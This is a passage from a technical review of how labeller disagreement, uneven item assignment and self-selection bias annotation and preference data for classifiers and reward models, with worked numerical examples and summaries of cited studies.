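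*Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) reports that a model using labellers' demographics equalled or beat several alternatives on both known and new labellers. However, the paper scored the average and the spread of the predictions for each text, and a model can get those right without correctly predicting which labeller will disagree.

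The most promising recent method predicts a person's labels from their earlier ones. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition to predict individual labellers' answers on four datasets. The two best systems overall put examples of the labeller's past answers in a language model's prompt. The winning team found large gains from these examples and almost none from demographics. The runner-up system, described in *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* (Ignatev, Li and colleagues, 2025), used ten examples per person.

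Even so, some labellers remained hard to predict. On the irony dataset, which had 506 labellers, the winning system got 28.9% of labels wrong, compared with 31.6% for always guessing the most frequent label, and no other team clearly beat that guess. Every labeller in the competition's test data also appeared in the training data. The method should extend to a new labeller who first labels ten items, but the competition did not test this.

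### A reward model trained on two kinds of labeller

Preference data show most plainly how a pooled model can end up representing nobody. Suppose type A labellers prefer the longer of two answers 90% of the time and type B labellers 20% of the time. Reward models usually rest on the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that one answer wins depends only on the difference in reward:

P(longer answer wins) = 1 / (1 + e^−(reward of longer − reward of shorter))

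The reward gap is the logit of the preference rate. If type A labellers supply 70% of the labels, the pooled rate is 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 20% = 69%.

| Who supplied the labels | Longer answer preferred | Reward gap (longer minus shorter) |
|---|---|---|
| Type A only | 90% | +2.20 |
| Type B only | 20% | −1.39 |
| 70% A, 30% B | 69% | +0.80 |
| 50% A, 50% B | 55% | +0.20 |
| 40% A, 60% B | 48% | −0.08 |

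The gap of +0.80 matches neither type of labeller, and its sign flips once type A's share falls below 43%. A labelling company can cause this flip by recruiting differently, even if no labeller changes their mind.

Training the chatbot can magnify the gap. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the standard method, in which the developer maximises reward minus a penalty for moving away from the original model. At the optimum, the odds of giving one answer over another are the original odds multiplied by e^(reward gap / *τ*), where *τ* is the weight of the penalty. If the original chatbot gave long and short answers equally often and *τ* is 0.2, a gap of +0.80 makes it give the long answer 98% of the time, which is more often than even type A prefers it. With a gap of −0.08, it gives the long answer 40% of the time.

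### What the pooled reward measures

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that the pooled reward is not, in general, the average of what labellers want. With unlimited data and every pair of answers equally likely to come up, the pooled model ranks answers by Borda count, which is the average probability that an answer beats the other answers. The last row of the table shows the difference. The average of the labellers' own reward gaps is 0.4 × 2.20 − 0.6 × 1.39 = +0.05, which slightly favours the longer answer, while the pooled model slightly favours the shorter one.

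The difference can be much larger because a comparison records which answer someone prefers but not how much it matters to them. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most users are well off and would rather not read about a grant for low-income students. If 80% of users each lose one unit of benefit from the information and 20% each gain ten, the average gain is 1.2 units per user. But only 20% of comparisons favour including the information, so the reward model gives a lower score to answers that include it.

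The result also gives labellers who want to influence the model a reason to misreport their preferences. Average benefit is not an obviously correct alternative, since it requires comparing one person's units of benefit with another's, which the choices alone don't allow. For example, Type A's gap of +2.20 could mean a strong preference or just a very consistent one.

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose estimating a distribution of rewards for each answer instead of a single number. A wide distribution is a sign that something missing from the data, such as the labeller's identity, affects the preference. They tested this on data that mixed two instructions, one to prefer helpful answers and one to prefer harmless ones. The method detected the conflict without being told which instruction applied, and penalising answers with widely spread rewards made the model much less likely to favour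 answers that broke safety rules. The method doesn't need labeller identifiers, but it also doesn't identify who disagrees.

### Careless labellers and labellers who disagree

The usual way to let labellers differ in a reward model is a rationality parameter, *β*. Liu, Shi and Sun give the formula as

P(first answer wins | labeller *i*) = 1 / (1 + e^−*β*ᵢ(*r*₁ − *r*₂))

where *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the rewards of the two answers. A high *β* means that the labeller nearly always picks the answer with the higher reward, and a *β* of zero means guessing. This is like the varying slopes that Rasch analysts reject, and it suits people who share a standard but differ in care or skill.

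The model can't represent types A and B. Any positive *β* makes the better-scoring answer the more likely choice, so the same reward gap can't produce both type A's 90% and type B's 20%. If type A has a *β* of 1, type B needs one of −0.63, and the model would predict that type B prefers worse answers on every other subject too, such as false statements over true ones. If the developer allows only positive values, the model treats type B's choices about length as noise. Liu, Shi and Sun describe extensions in which *β* varies with the type of prompt or the labeller's background. These help with a labeller who is an expert in medicine but guesses about law, but they still treat a difference in taste as a difference in reliability.

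Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, model carelessness more directly. A labeller attends to a fraction *η* of the comparisons and flips a coin on the rest:

P(first answer wins) = *η* *p* + (1 − *η*)/2

Here *p* is the probability under full attention. As with the harmful comments, coin flips weaken a preference without reversing it. Type A labellers who attend 80% of the time would choose the longer answer 82% of the time, and even complete inattention would not lower that to type B's 20%.

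Companies commonly check labellers against an expert, which can penalise careful labellers. If the expert is of type A, a careful type B labeller agrees with the expert on length only 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 26% of the time, while someone who flips a coin agrees 50% of the time, so the check would rank the coin flipper higher. The check is also expensive. On three of the four preference datasets that Liu, Wang and colleagues examined, an expert would need to inspect about 100 to 500 labels per person to separate attentive from inattentive labellers reliably, even under ideal conditions.

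They recommend showing labellers some comparisons twice and checking whether the answers match. If a fraction *η* of labellers are attentive but still choose at random on a fraction *δ* of the repeats, and the rest always choose at random, the expected agreement is 1/2 + *η*(1 − *δ*)/2. With *δ* at 0.1, attentive labellers match themselves 95% of the time and the others 50%, whatever their tastes.

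The check works only if *δ* is small and known, because the repeats measure *η*(1 − *δ*), not *η*. In the experiment by Abercrombie and colleagues, people changed about a quarter of their answers on contentious items. A repeat check also misses labellers who follow a fixed rule without reading the answers, such as always picking the longer one, because their choices would match every time.

### One target or several

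A personalised reward model can represent types A and B without treating either as unreliable. In Liu, Shi and Sun's version, the reward is *v*ᵀΘ*φ*, where *v* describes the labeller, *φ* describes the answer, and the matrix Θ contains a weight for each combination of labeller characteristic and answer feature. If type were the only characteristic and length the only feature, Θ would contain two numbers, +2.20 and −1.39. In real data, nobody knows the types in advance. If *v* contains demographics, the results from Llama 3 suggest that it will predict little about a new person. If *v* contains earlier choices, each new user has to make some before the model can use them to predict that user's preferences.

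The argument for a single pooled target is strongest where one rule must apply to everyone. A site with a common policy can't remove a comment for some readers and keep it for others, and the correct dose of a drug doesn't depend on who asks. Separate terms for labellers also preserve their mistakes. A model that perfectly predicts a labeller who misses sarcasm will miss it too, and will still score well on the usual test of such models, accuracy on each person's own labels. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of more than 110 papers, adds that models built around demographic groups can obscure differences within a group, or reproduce stereotypes when a group has few labels.

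The argument for modelling labellers separately is that pooling their labels also favours some labellers over others. In the example, the pooled reward favoured long or short answers depending on who had done more of the labelling, which developers rarely choose. Xu and Jurgens note that a consensus label can average out minority views, and that most fairness tests in this field report gaps between groups without defining a fair result.

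A developer can model labellers separately and still release one model. Once the rates for types A and B are known, the developer can weight the types equally and get a reward gap of +0.20, weight them to match the intended users, or look for an answer that both types accept. The developer can do none of this with pooled data if nobody kept the labeller identifiers. With only about ten labels per person, individual estimates will be poor, so partial pooling or a few broad groups is more realistic. With hundreds per person, separate terms for each labeller are worth having for tasks that ask for opinions. For tasks with a written standard, these terms are mainly useful for finding people who misapply it.

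## When items are not assigned to labellers at random

A classifier trained on labels from severe and lenient people learns an average of their standards if they all label the same mix of posts. But if the severe people mostly label one kind of post, their severity looks like a property of those posts. An analyst who knows who labelled each post can often distinguish a severe labeller from a harmful topic, but sometimes it is impossible to separate the two.

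### A false gap of 12 points

Suppose a site has posts about football and posts about politics, and the two kinds are equally harmful. Labeller A marks 40% of either kind as harmful and labeller B marks 20%, so A is more severe. A labels 80% of the football posts and 20% of the politics posts, and B labels the rest. The shares marked as harmful are:

football: 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 20% = 36%

politics: 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 20% = 24%

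The data show a gap of 12 points between two kinds of post that don't differ. This gap equals the difference in assignment times the difference in severity:

(0.8 − 0.2) × (0.4 − 0.2) = 0.12

More labels from A and B, with posts divided in the same way, would only make the gap more statistically significant. A classifier that could use only the topic, and flagged posts with an estimated probability above 30%, would flag every football post and no politics posts. Its probabilities would also look accurate on test data that A and B had divided in the same way.

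The gap depends on how the site divides the posts:

| Assignment | Football posts marked | Politics posts marked | Gap in the raw data | Gap within each labeller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random: A labels half of each kind | 30% | 30% | 0 | 0 |
| Uneven: A labels 80% of football and 20% of politics | 36% | 24% | 12 points | 0 |
| Separate: A labels all football, B all politics | 40% | 20% | 20 points | Unknown |

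Random assignment removes the gap between football and politics posts because A's severity then raises both figures equally. When assignment is uneven, a model with a term for each labeller removes the gap by comparing the two topics within each labeller. A's figure is 40% for both topics, and B's is 20% for both.

When each labeller handles a different topic, the design is nested, so we cannot compare topics within a labeller. The figures of 40% and 20% could differ because A is more severe, because the football posts are more harmful, or both. A larger dataset would produce the same percentages. Only further information, such as A's labels on some politics posts, could settle the question.

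### Ignorable assignment and how it fails

Every labeller would give some label to every item if asked, but a dataset contains only some of these labels. Assignment is ignorable if, given what the model includes, whether a label is in the data is unrelated to what that label would be:

*O*(*i*, *j*) is independent of *L*(*i*, *j*), given the variables in the model

Here *L* is the label that labeller *i* would give item *j*, and *O* is 1 if the labeller labels the item and 0 otherwise. Whether an assignment is ignorable depends on the model. The uneven split of football and politics posts is ignorable for a model that includes both the topic and the labeller, but not for one that includes only the topic. Some methods assume the strictest version of ignorability. *Surrogate Representation Inference for Text and Image Annotations* (2025), for example, assumes that people label a random sample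 of the texts.

Real projects depart from random assignment in several ways. Companies route items by language or specialty, so if the Spanish speakers are unusually severe, Spanish posts will look unusually harmful. Similarly, if one group labels a whole batch and nothing else, the group's severity can be mistaken for a property of the batch. *Truth Inference on Sparse Crowdsourcing Data with Local Differential Privacy* (2018) describes how workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk see all the tasks and choose which to answer. Chatbot users often judge answers to their own prompts.

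Teams also send hard items to senior labellers, which can reverse a comparison of skill. A senior who is right on 80% of hard items looks worse than a junior who is right on 95% of easy ones, even if the junior would get only 60% of the hard ones right. Estimates of item characteristics, such as difficulty, can also be biased. Wullschleger and colleagues warn that this could happen in their models if those characteristics correlate with labellers' demographics.

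### Overlap

It is tempting to conclude that a multilevel model makes random assignment unnecessary, since it estimates each labeller's severity and removes it. This worked for the uneven split because both labellers had labelled both kinds of post, a condition known as overlap. The less they overlap, the less precise the comparison becomes. With 1,000 posts of each kind and one label per post, the standard error of the gap within labellers is:

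| Share of football posts that A labels (B labels the same share of politics posts) | Standard error of the gap |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 points |
| 80% | 2.5 points |
| 99% | 10 points |
| 100% | No estimate |

At 99%, A has labelled only ten politics posts and B only ten football posts. The site would need about 25 times as many labels to match the precision of an even split.

When no labeller works on more than one topic, a regression with a fixed effect for each labeller can't separate topic from labeller, and the software drops a term or reports an error. A multilevel model still produces an estimate of the difference between topics. If 50 people label only football posts and another 50 label only politics posts, the model attributes the difference between the two groups' averages to the posts, because it assumes that all 100 people's severities come from the same distribution. That assumption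 is reasonable if the site assigned people to topics at random. Otherwise, the estimate may be wrong without any sign of it in the output.

Overlap also lets the analyst check whether a labeller's severity is the same for both topics. If A marked 40% of football posts and 20% of politics posts, while B marked 20% of each, A's labels would show a gap of 20 percentage points and B's would show none. A single severity term per labeller can't represent this difference, but a random slope for topic can if enough labellers see both kinds of post.

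### Why shrinkage leaves some of the bias

Even with overlap, an ordinary multilevel model leaves some bias when severity is related to the kind of item that labellers receive, which it assumes is not the case. Imagine a large pool in which half the labellers are like A and half like B, with the same uneven split of topics. The model shrinks each labeller's estimated severity towards the pool's average, so it attributes too little of the A-type labellers' high marking rate to their severity. Most of the posts they label are about football, so the model attributes part of the rest to football. In a linear model, the false gap would be roughly:

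| Labels per labeller | Without labeller terms | Ordinary multilevel model |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12 points | 10.4 points |
| 50 | 12 points | 5.7 points |
| 200 | 12 points | 1.8 points |
| 1,000 | 12 points | 0.4 points |

When each labeller has given ten labels, which is typical of some crowd datasets, the labeller terms hardly help. This is because random effects are equivalent to fixed effects with a penalty on large values, as Hazlett and Wainstein show in *Understanding, Choosing, and Unifying Multilevel and Fixed Effect Approaches*, and the penalty stops them from fully adjusting for the differences between groups.

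One solution is to give each labeller a fixed effect, with no penalty. The estimated gap then comes only from comparisons within labellers, and in this example it is zero. However, the model can't also estimate the effect of a labeller's age or training, because the labeller's own term absorbs it.

The other repair, which Mundlak proposed in 1978, keeps the random effects and adds labeller averages. Here the average is the share of each labeller's posts that are about football:

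label(*i*, *j*) = average + gap × football(*j*) + *b* × football share(*i*) + labeller(*i*) + remainder(*i*, *j*)

The football share is 0.8 for A-type labellers and 0.2 for B-type labellers. Their marking rates differ by 0.2, so *b* is 0.2/0.6, or 0.33, and the gap is zero. The new term accounts for the part of severity that is related to the mix of posts, so the random effects are unrelated to that mix. Hazlett and Wainstein show that in a linear model, adding this term gives the same estimate of the gap as fixed effects. *Explaining Fixed Effects* (2014) also recommends Mundlak's method and argues against treating fixed effects as the default.

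This problem has been known for decades. *Fitting Multilevel Models When Predictors and Group Effects Correlate* (2006) mentions that the problem makes many social scientists with an econometric background sceptical of multilevel models, and *The importance of group level predictors in multilevel models* (2023) warns against assuming that fitting such a model is enough to control for the groups. Hazlett and Wainstein reviewed published research and found that only one of the 24 education articles that could have had this bias dealt with it.

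The bias is harder to remove from yes/no labels. In *Comparing multilevel and fixed effect approaches in the generalized linear model setting*, Bai, Ferguson and colleagues (2024) found that neither repair fully removes it in models such as logistic regression. Fixed effects do worse when groups are small. For example, a labeller who marked none of their ten posts gets an infinitely low severity estimate and contributes nothing to the comparison. Bai and colleagues recommend using the multilevel model with averages and calculating the margin of error with a bootstrap that resamples whole groups. Their results are for data with one kind of grouping, whereas labels are grouped by both item and labeller.

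### Labels that are missing because of the answer

Neither repair works if labellers choose items according to the answer they would give. Suppose A would mark 40 of 100 football posts as harmful but skips half of the other 60 because they seem dull. A then marks 40 of the 70 posts labelled, or 57%. If A would also mark 40% of politics posts and skips none of them, A's own labels show a false gap of 17 points between the two topics.

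If the site records skips, the analyst can at least set limits on the true figure. A marked 40 football posts, left 30 unmarked and skipped 30. A's true figure for football must therefore be between 40% (if A would have marked none of the skipped posts) and 70% (if A would have marked them all). The figure for politics is within that range, so the data are compatible with no gap.

Selection based on answers already in the data is less of a problem. Liu, Shi and Sun note that preference data collection often uses adaptive querying, in which earlier answers influence which questions come next. A model that includes those earlier answers can account for this influence.

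A company can also make assignment non-random when it tries to save money. *Minority Reports* (Liao, Klugmann and colleagues, 2025) describes a rule that cancels an assignment if it predicts that the labeller will disagree with the majority. In simulations on two image datasets, the rule cancelled 35% of repeat labels and still preserved more than 99.9% of the majority-vote labels. This suits a team that only needs the majority's answer, but it would distort a study of labeller effects. If 20% of labels would differ from the majority, a rule that cancels 75% of those and 25% of the others would also cut the work by 35%, but only 7.7% of the remaining labels would differ from the majority. Labellers with unusual standards would lose most of their assignments, and those who remained would seem more alike than the original pool.

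### Selective labels in expert decisions

Sometimes an expert's decision determines whether anyone can observe the right label, which is known as the selective-labels problem. For example, nobody finds out whether a defendant who was denied bail would have returned to court without committing another crime, or whether a rejected loan applicant would have repaid the loan. Chen, Li and Mao (2023) point out in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* that a model trained only on people with observed outcomes may fail on everyone else, especially if the experts used information missing from the data.

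Differences in severity between judges can help here if judges receive cases at random. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90% of defendants and a strict judge releases 60%, all of whom the lenient judge would also have released. Of all the lenient judge's defendants, 18% are released and reoffend, compared with 6% of the strict judge's.

| Judge | Released and reoffended | Not released | Possible reoffending rate if the judge had released everyone |
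|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 18% | 10% | 18% to 28% |
| Strict | 6% | 40% | 6% to 46% |

Random assignment means that both judges see the same mix of defendants, so the true rate must lie in both ranges, which puts it between 18% and 28%. Chen and colleagues prove that such bounds are the tightest possible without further assumptions.

To get a single figure, they need another assumption, which requires the difference in the judges' leniency to be unrelated to defendants' unrecorded risk. The estimate is then the difference in reoffending divided by the difference in release:

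(18% − 6%) / (90% − 60%) = 40%

This is outside the possible range, so the assumption must be false in this example. The 40% is the reoffending rate of the defendants whom only the lenient judge released. These defendants are riskier than average because the strict judge could partly recognise risk. Chen and colleagues call the assumption very strong and often implausible.

They tested their methods on 10,459 home loan applications with known outcomes, hiding the outcomes of those that ten simulated loan officers rejected. A classifier trained with the bounds did better than one trained with the single-figure method, even when the data met the extra assumption, perhaps because the bounds are easier to estimate reliably. Reweighting the approved applications by their recorded features did about as well as making no correction, because the simulated officers also used information missing from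 the data.

De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that standard corrections often fail even if the data contain everything the experts used. One likely reason is a lack of overlap, since if every expert rejects a certain kind of case, there are no outcomes for that kind to reweight. They propose using the experts' agreement to fill in missing labels, which, according to Chen and colleagues, treats consistent rejection as evidence of a bad outcome. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) reports simulations in which combining experts' decisions with observed outcomes did best in every case except the method's known failure mode. However, experts can also agree because they share a prejudice, which the filled-in labels would then pass on to the model.

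### Inverse-propensity weighting

Another way to correct for uneven assignment is to give more weight to labels that were unlikely to be in the data. Inverse-propensity weighting multiplies each label by 1/*e*, where *e* is the probability that this labeller labels this item, known as the propensity. For football posts, A's labels get a weight of 1/0.8 = 1.25 and B's get 1/0.2 = 5. The weighted share of football posts marked as harmful is:

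(0.8 × 1.25 × 40% + 0.2 × 5 × 20%) / (0.8 × 1.25 + 0.2 × 5) = 30%

The same calculation for politics posts also gives 30%, so the false gap disappears. Weighting also requires overlap, because B's weight would be 1/0 if B never labelled football posts.

Ueda, Takeuchi and Kashima (2023), in *Mitigating Observation Biases in Crowdsourced Label Aggregation*, used these weights to estimate the true labels of individual items. In an ordinary majority vote, the people who label the most items have the most influence. Ueda and colleagues weighted each vote by 1/*e* and also built the weights into the Dawid–Skene model and GLAD. The true propensities were unknown, so they estimated them by fitting simple patterns to the table of who had labelled what.

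They tested the methods on four datasets. In two of them, people who labelled more items were less accurate, with correlations of −0.384 and −0.377 between participation and accuracy. Some of the most active workers were right only about half the time on yes/no questions. The table shows accuracy with two labels per item, with the middle of the three settings that Ueda and colleagues tried for the propensity estimates:

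| Dataset | Correlation | Majority vote: plain / weighted | Dawid–Skene: plain / weighted | GLAD: plain / weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence follow from another? | −0.38 | 76.9% / 80.9% | 75.7% / 78.1% | 78.8% / 80.9% |
| Order of events | −0.38 | 78.9% / 82.5% | 84.2% / 84.4% | 83.5% / 84.6% |
| Word meanings | +0.06 | 97.3% / 97.9% | 98.8% / 98.0% | 99.1% / 98.2% |
| Sentiment | +0.10 | 88.2% / 88.0% | 90.0% / 90.2% | 90.4% / 90.0% |

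Weighting improved all three methods on the two datasets with negative correlations. With the best setting for each method, the largest gain was 4.1 points, for Dawid–Skene on the sentence pairs. With eight labels per item, the gains were much smaller, and weighting sometimes reduced accuracy.

The gains for majority vote come from how the weights break ties. When two people answer a yes/no question, the weights matter only if they disagree, and the weighted vote then takes the answer of the person who was less likely to label that item. This helps when the most active workers are guessing but hurts when they are the most skilled, as on Phrase Detectives, where a handful of skilled players had given most of the labels.

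Ueda and colleagues confirmed the danger in a simulation with 20 workers, 100 items and about three labels per item. Weighting helped more as the correlation between participation and accuracy became more negative, but the plain vote was more accurate when the correlation was zero or positive. A team usually can't tell in advance which situation it is in, because calculating the correlation requires true labels. Checking a sample of items against an expert's labels would give a rough idea.

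Weighting also made all three methods more robust when Ueda and colleagues added artificial workers who colluded by giving identical random answers. But these workers labelled every item, which gave them low weights. Colluders who spread the same labels over many accounts would be harder to detect, because each account would look like an occasional worker.

In a follow-up, *Mitigating Voter Attribute Bias for Fair Opinion Aggregation* (2023) balanced the influence of groups of labellers instead of individuals. A weighted majority vote worked well on sparse data, and a modified Dawid–Skene model combined with data splitting worked well on dense data. The study considered only one characteristic with two groups.

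### Choosing the probabilities in advance

A team that decides who reviews what can set the assignment probabilities itself instead of estimating them. *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (Chew and Williams, 2026) applies this to a common workflow in which two people label each item in a sample and an expert reviews some of the results. Many teams send the expert only the items on which the two disagreed, so the expert never sees the items that both got wrong in the same way.

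Chew and Williams instead require every kind of item to have some known chance of review. Suppose two people label 1,000 posts and disagree on 100. The expert reviews all 100, plus a random tenth of the 900 on which they agreed. If the expert overturns 9 of those 90 agreed labels, about 90 of the 900 are wrong, since each sampled post represents ten. Reviewing only the disagreements would not reveal these errors.

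Their method also uses the labels that the expert did not review. It first predicts the expert's label from the other information and then corrects the prediction:

corrected label = prediction + (*V* / *ρ*) × (expert's label − prediction)

*V* is 1 if the expert reviewed the item and 0 if not, and *ρ* is the probability of review. For example, if the prediction is 0.2, the expert would say yes (1), and *ρ* is 0.1, then the corrected label is 0.2 without a review and 0.2 + 10 × 0.8 = 8.2 with one. Neither is a sensible label for a single post, but the average is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 8.2 = 1, which matches the expert's label. A poor prediction makes the result less precise but does not bias it.

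A second correction of the same form extends the results from the human-labelled sample to a larger set labelled by a classifier. In the experiments, the method's confidence intervals were as reliable as intended. When the ordinary labels contained useful information, its typical error was 10% to 17% lower than with expert labels alone. The method defines the right answer as the expert's label, so it can't correct the expert's own severity.

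### Users who judge answers to their own prompts

Preference data often come from chatbot users who type a prompt and choose between two answers. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) analyses this as a causal problem, with the prompt and answers as the treatment and the user's choice as the outcome. Users choose their own prompts, and whatever makes them ask a question may also affect which answer they prefer. For example, medical experts ask about niche topics, receive answers full of jargon and tend to like them. A reward model trained without information about the users could then score such answers highly for everyone, although a layperson might have preferred simpler ones.

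Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested the effect of overlap using a preference dataset with two parts. One part contains requests for help, with answers judged on helpfulness, and the other contains attempts to provoke harmful answers, with answers judged on harmlessness. In a version with added artificial labels, each pair of answers is judged on both criteria. They varied how often the criterion in the training data matched the type of prompt, from 50%, which amounts to random assignment, to 100%, as in the original data.

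With a 100% match, all three reward models were right on just under 55% of mismatched test cases, where guessing would give 50%. All three improved as the training data included more mismatched cases. A model trained to remove information about the prompt type from its representation of the text was more accurate than the others, especially when the match was strong but not complete. Each model also received the labeller's criterion as an input. Real preference data rarely include this, so the problem is probably harder in practice.

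The confounding may do little harm if the chatbot's future users resemble its past ones. If only doctors ask a certain kind of question, a reward model that has learned which answers doctors prefer will serve them well. The problem arises when the model has to predict other people's preferences, for example when patients start to ask the same questions. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar regard randomly allocating prompts and answers across a representative group of people as the gold standard. A drawback is that someone who didn't write the prompt may not know what its author wanted.

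### Random assignment and shared items

The simplest way to prevent these problems is to draw each item's labellers at random from everyone qualified to label it. Liao and colleagues' data came from a professional platform that does this, so it is feasible on a commercial scale. If people work in batches, each batch should contain a random selection of items. If a batch contains only football posts, giving it to a randomly chosen labeller balances severity only over many batches. Random assignment also does not control who joins the pool, which affects the average severity of all the labels.

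Random assignment makes the false gap zero on average, but A may still get more football posts than B by chance. Balanced assignment avoids this by giving each labeller exactly the same mix of posts, which a crossed design does automatically. Hazlett and Wainstein note that with exact balance, fixed effects, random effects and a plain regression all give the same estimate of the gap.

Some routing is unavoidable, because a person who doesn't read Spanish can't label Spanish posts. The team then needs linking items, which are items that labellers from different groups all label. Bilingual labellers can label posts in both languages, and specialists in different fields can all label some general items. If A labels only football posts and B labels only politics posts, having B also label 100 of A's football posts would show how much their severity differs on football. Applying that difference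 to politics assumes that it is the same there. The team can check this assumption by having A label some of B's politics posts.

When several people label the same item, fewer labels are left for new items. *Capturing Requirements for a Data Annotation Tool for Intensive Care* (2023) describes this trade-off for doctors labelling hospital admissions. Estimating each doctor's bias requires several doctors to label the same admission, but their time is scarce and the project also needs to cover as many admissions as possible. The proposed tool therefore lets the team adjust how much the doctors' assignments overlap, and it records who gave each label.

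The same approach works when only part of the assignment can be random. Senior labellers can receive a random sample of easy items along with the hard ones, and a chatbot company can show a random fraction of prompts to people who didn't write them. A site that allows skipping can record each skip and ask a randomly chosen second person to label the post. These second labels show whether the skipped posts are unusual, but not how the people who skipped them would have labelled them.

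## Self-selection into and out of labelling work

Most of the people who labelled a set of Icelandic blog comments came from Facebook groups, where advertisements asked for help with training models to detect hate speech. According to *Hotter and Colder* (2025), the 170 participants gave an average of 113.7 labels each, but the median was 27.5, so the more active half supplied at least 88% of the labels. Participation fell for tasks later in the sequence.

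These labellers chose whether to join, how much to label and when to stop. Each choice can affect the data if it is related to the labels people give. For example, someone who responds to an appeal about hate speech may have a broader view of what counts as hateful than someone who ignores it.

### Why random assignment does not help

Suppose half of a site's users are severe and would mark 40% of comments as harmful, while the other half are lenient and would mark 20%. The average user would mark 30%. If 10% of the lenient users join the labelling pool but 5% of the severe ones do, two thirds of the pool is lenient, and the average labeller marks 26.7%. If the lenient labellers then label 300 comments each and the severe ones 100, six sevenths of the labels come from lenient people, and only 22.9% of labels are "harmful".

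Assigning comments at random within this pool would prevent the false gap between football and politics posts described earlier, but both kinds would come out at 22.9% instead of 30%. Random assignment determines which available person labels each comment, but it doesn't affect who is available or for how long.

Labellers can differ in how many labels they contribute because some stop sooner, for instance if severe labellers find the comments upsetting and leave early. If everyone gets the tasks in the same order, the missing labels are concentrated in the last tasks, which only the people who stay complete. *Hotter and Colder* suggests randomising the order, which would spread the labels more evenly over the tasks, but people who leave early would still contribute fewer labels.

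In their 2024 paper, Eckman and colleagues explain that selection bias arises when people's propensity to take part is correlated with their propensity to give a certain label. They give the example of a cyclist who is annoyed by cars in bike lanes, and who is therefore more likely both to sign up to label photos of possible violations and to see violations in them. For an average, the size of the bias is:

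bias = covariance of participation and marking rate / average participation

Participation here is the expected number of labels from a member of the population. In the example, that is 0.10 × 300 = 30 for a lenient user and 0.05 × 100 = 5 for a severe one, with an average of 17.5. The covariance is −125, so the bias is −125/17.5 = −7.1 percentage points, which is the gap between 30% and 22.9%. The size of the pool does not appear in the formula, so recruiting more people in the same way leaves the bias unchanged. A pool can also differ greatly from the population without any bias, as long as the traits that differ are unrelated to the labels.

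Labelling pools often have unusual demographics. Eckman and colleagues report that 22% of the people who labelled data for InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 model, were Filipino and 22% were Bangladeshi.

### How a few people come to do most of the work

Community Notes, a fact-checking system on the social network X, has unusually complete public records of who labelled what. Users write notes that correct misleading posts, and other users rate how helpful the notes are. Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes*, analysed about 184 million ratings by 1.3 million people and found that about 20% of the raters had given 80% of the ratings. The Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 if everyone gives the same number of ratings and close to 1 if one person gives nearly all of them, was 0.78. Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two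 Fault Lines*, used data from June 2026 and kept only people with at least ten ratings. They also found that a small minority had given most of the ratings, with a Gini coefficient of 0.718.

Other kinds of labelling can be just as concentrated. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that roughly 20 crowd workers supplied about 80% of the early Anthropic preference data it describes. In *Aya Dataset* (2024), a multilingual collection of instructions and answers, at most five people supplied all the examples in each of 12 languages.

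*Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021) gives enough detail about one image dataset, CIFAR-10N, to work out what such concentration costs. Its 747 workers labelled 201 images each on average, with a standard deviation of 329, and the middle half labelled between 30 and 220. The number of equally active people who would give the same precision is:

effective number of people = number of people / (1 + (standard deviation / mean)²)

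The effective number of labellers in CIFAR-10N is 747 / (1 + (329/201)²), or about 203. Differences between labellers add as much variance to an average over all the labels as they would if 203 people, rather than 747, had shared the work equally.

That calculation assumes that active and inactive people label alike on average, which isn't true of Community Notes. Nudo and colleagues found that the most active raters were considerably more politically polarised than the rest and kept returning to notes on posts by the same authors. When the researchers reran X's published algorithm without a small fraction of the most active raters, the set of notes shown to the public changed substantially. Their political analysis covers only the roughly 10% of ratings that were on posts by authors with a known party leaning. Community Notes raters are volunteers who choose what to rate, so the link between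 activity and opinion may be weaker among paid workers who are assigned items.

### Weighting by label or by person

An ordinary average or a standard training run counts every label equally, so a person with 300 labels has three times the influence of a person with 100. Averaging each person's labels first and then averaging over people changes the result in the example from 22.9% to 26.7%. This removes the effect of how much people labelled but not the effect of who joined, which accounts for the remaining 3.3 points.

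Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, apply the same idea to training on preferences and call it "one person, one voice". They divide the weight of each comparison by the number of comparisons its labeller supplied.

The disadvantage of giving every labeller equal weight is that someone who labelled three comments carelessly counts as much as someone who labelled 3,000 with care. The choice between weighting by labeller and weighting by label can matter a lot. On the professional platform they studied, Liao and colleagues removed six of 94 labellers because each had completed fewer than 100 tasks. Those six were 6% of the labellers, but the whole clean-up removed only 349 of about 1.04 million labels.

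A compromise is to weight each person's average by its precision, as a multilevel model does. With the labeller variance of 0.67 and remainder variance of 1.33 from the earlier worked example, a person with *n* labels gets a weight of 1/(0.67 + 1.33/*n*). Someone with 400 labels then gets about 1.5 times the weight of someone with four, compared with 100 times when every label counts equally. But if prolific people have different standards, the result still leans slightly towards theirs.

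### People who leave

Drop-out can be far larger than a finished dataset suggests. Two studies asked crowd workers to judge the truthfulness of statements and counted everyone who started. *The Many Dimensions of Truthfulness* (2021) describes the first and *In Crowd Veritas* (2025) the second:

| Study | Started | Finished | Left voluntarily | Failed quality checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Many Dimensions of Truthfulness* | 681 | 29% | 52% | 18% |
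| *In Crowd Veritas* | 2,742 | 11% | 75% | 14% |

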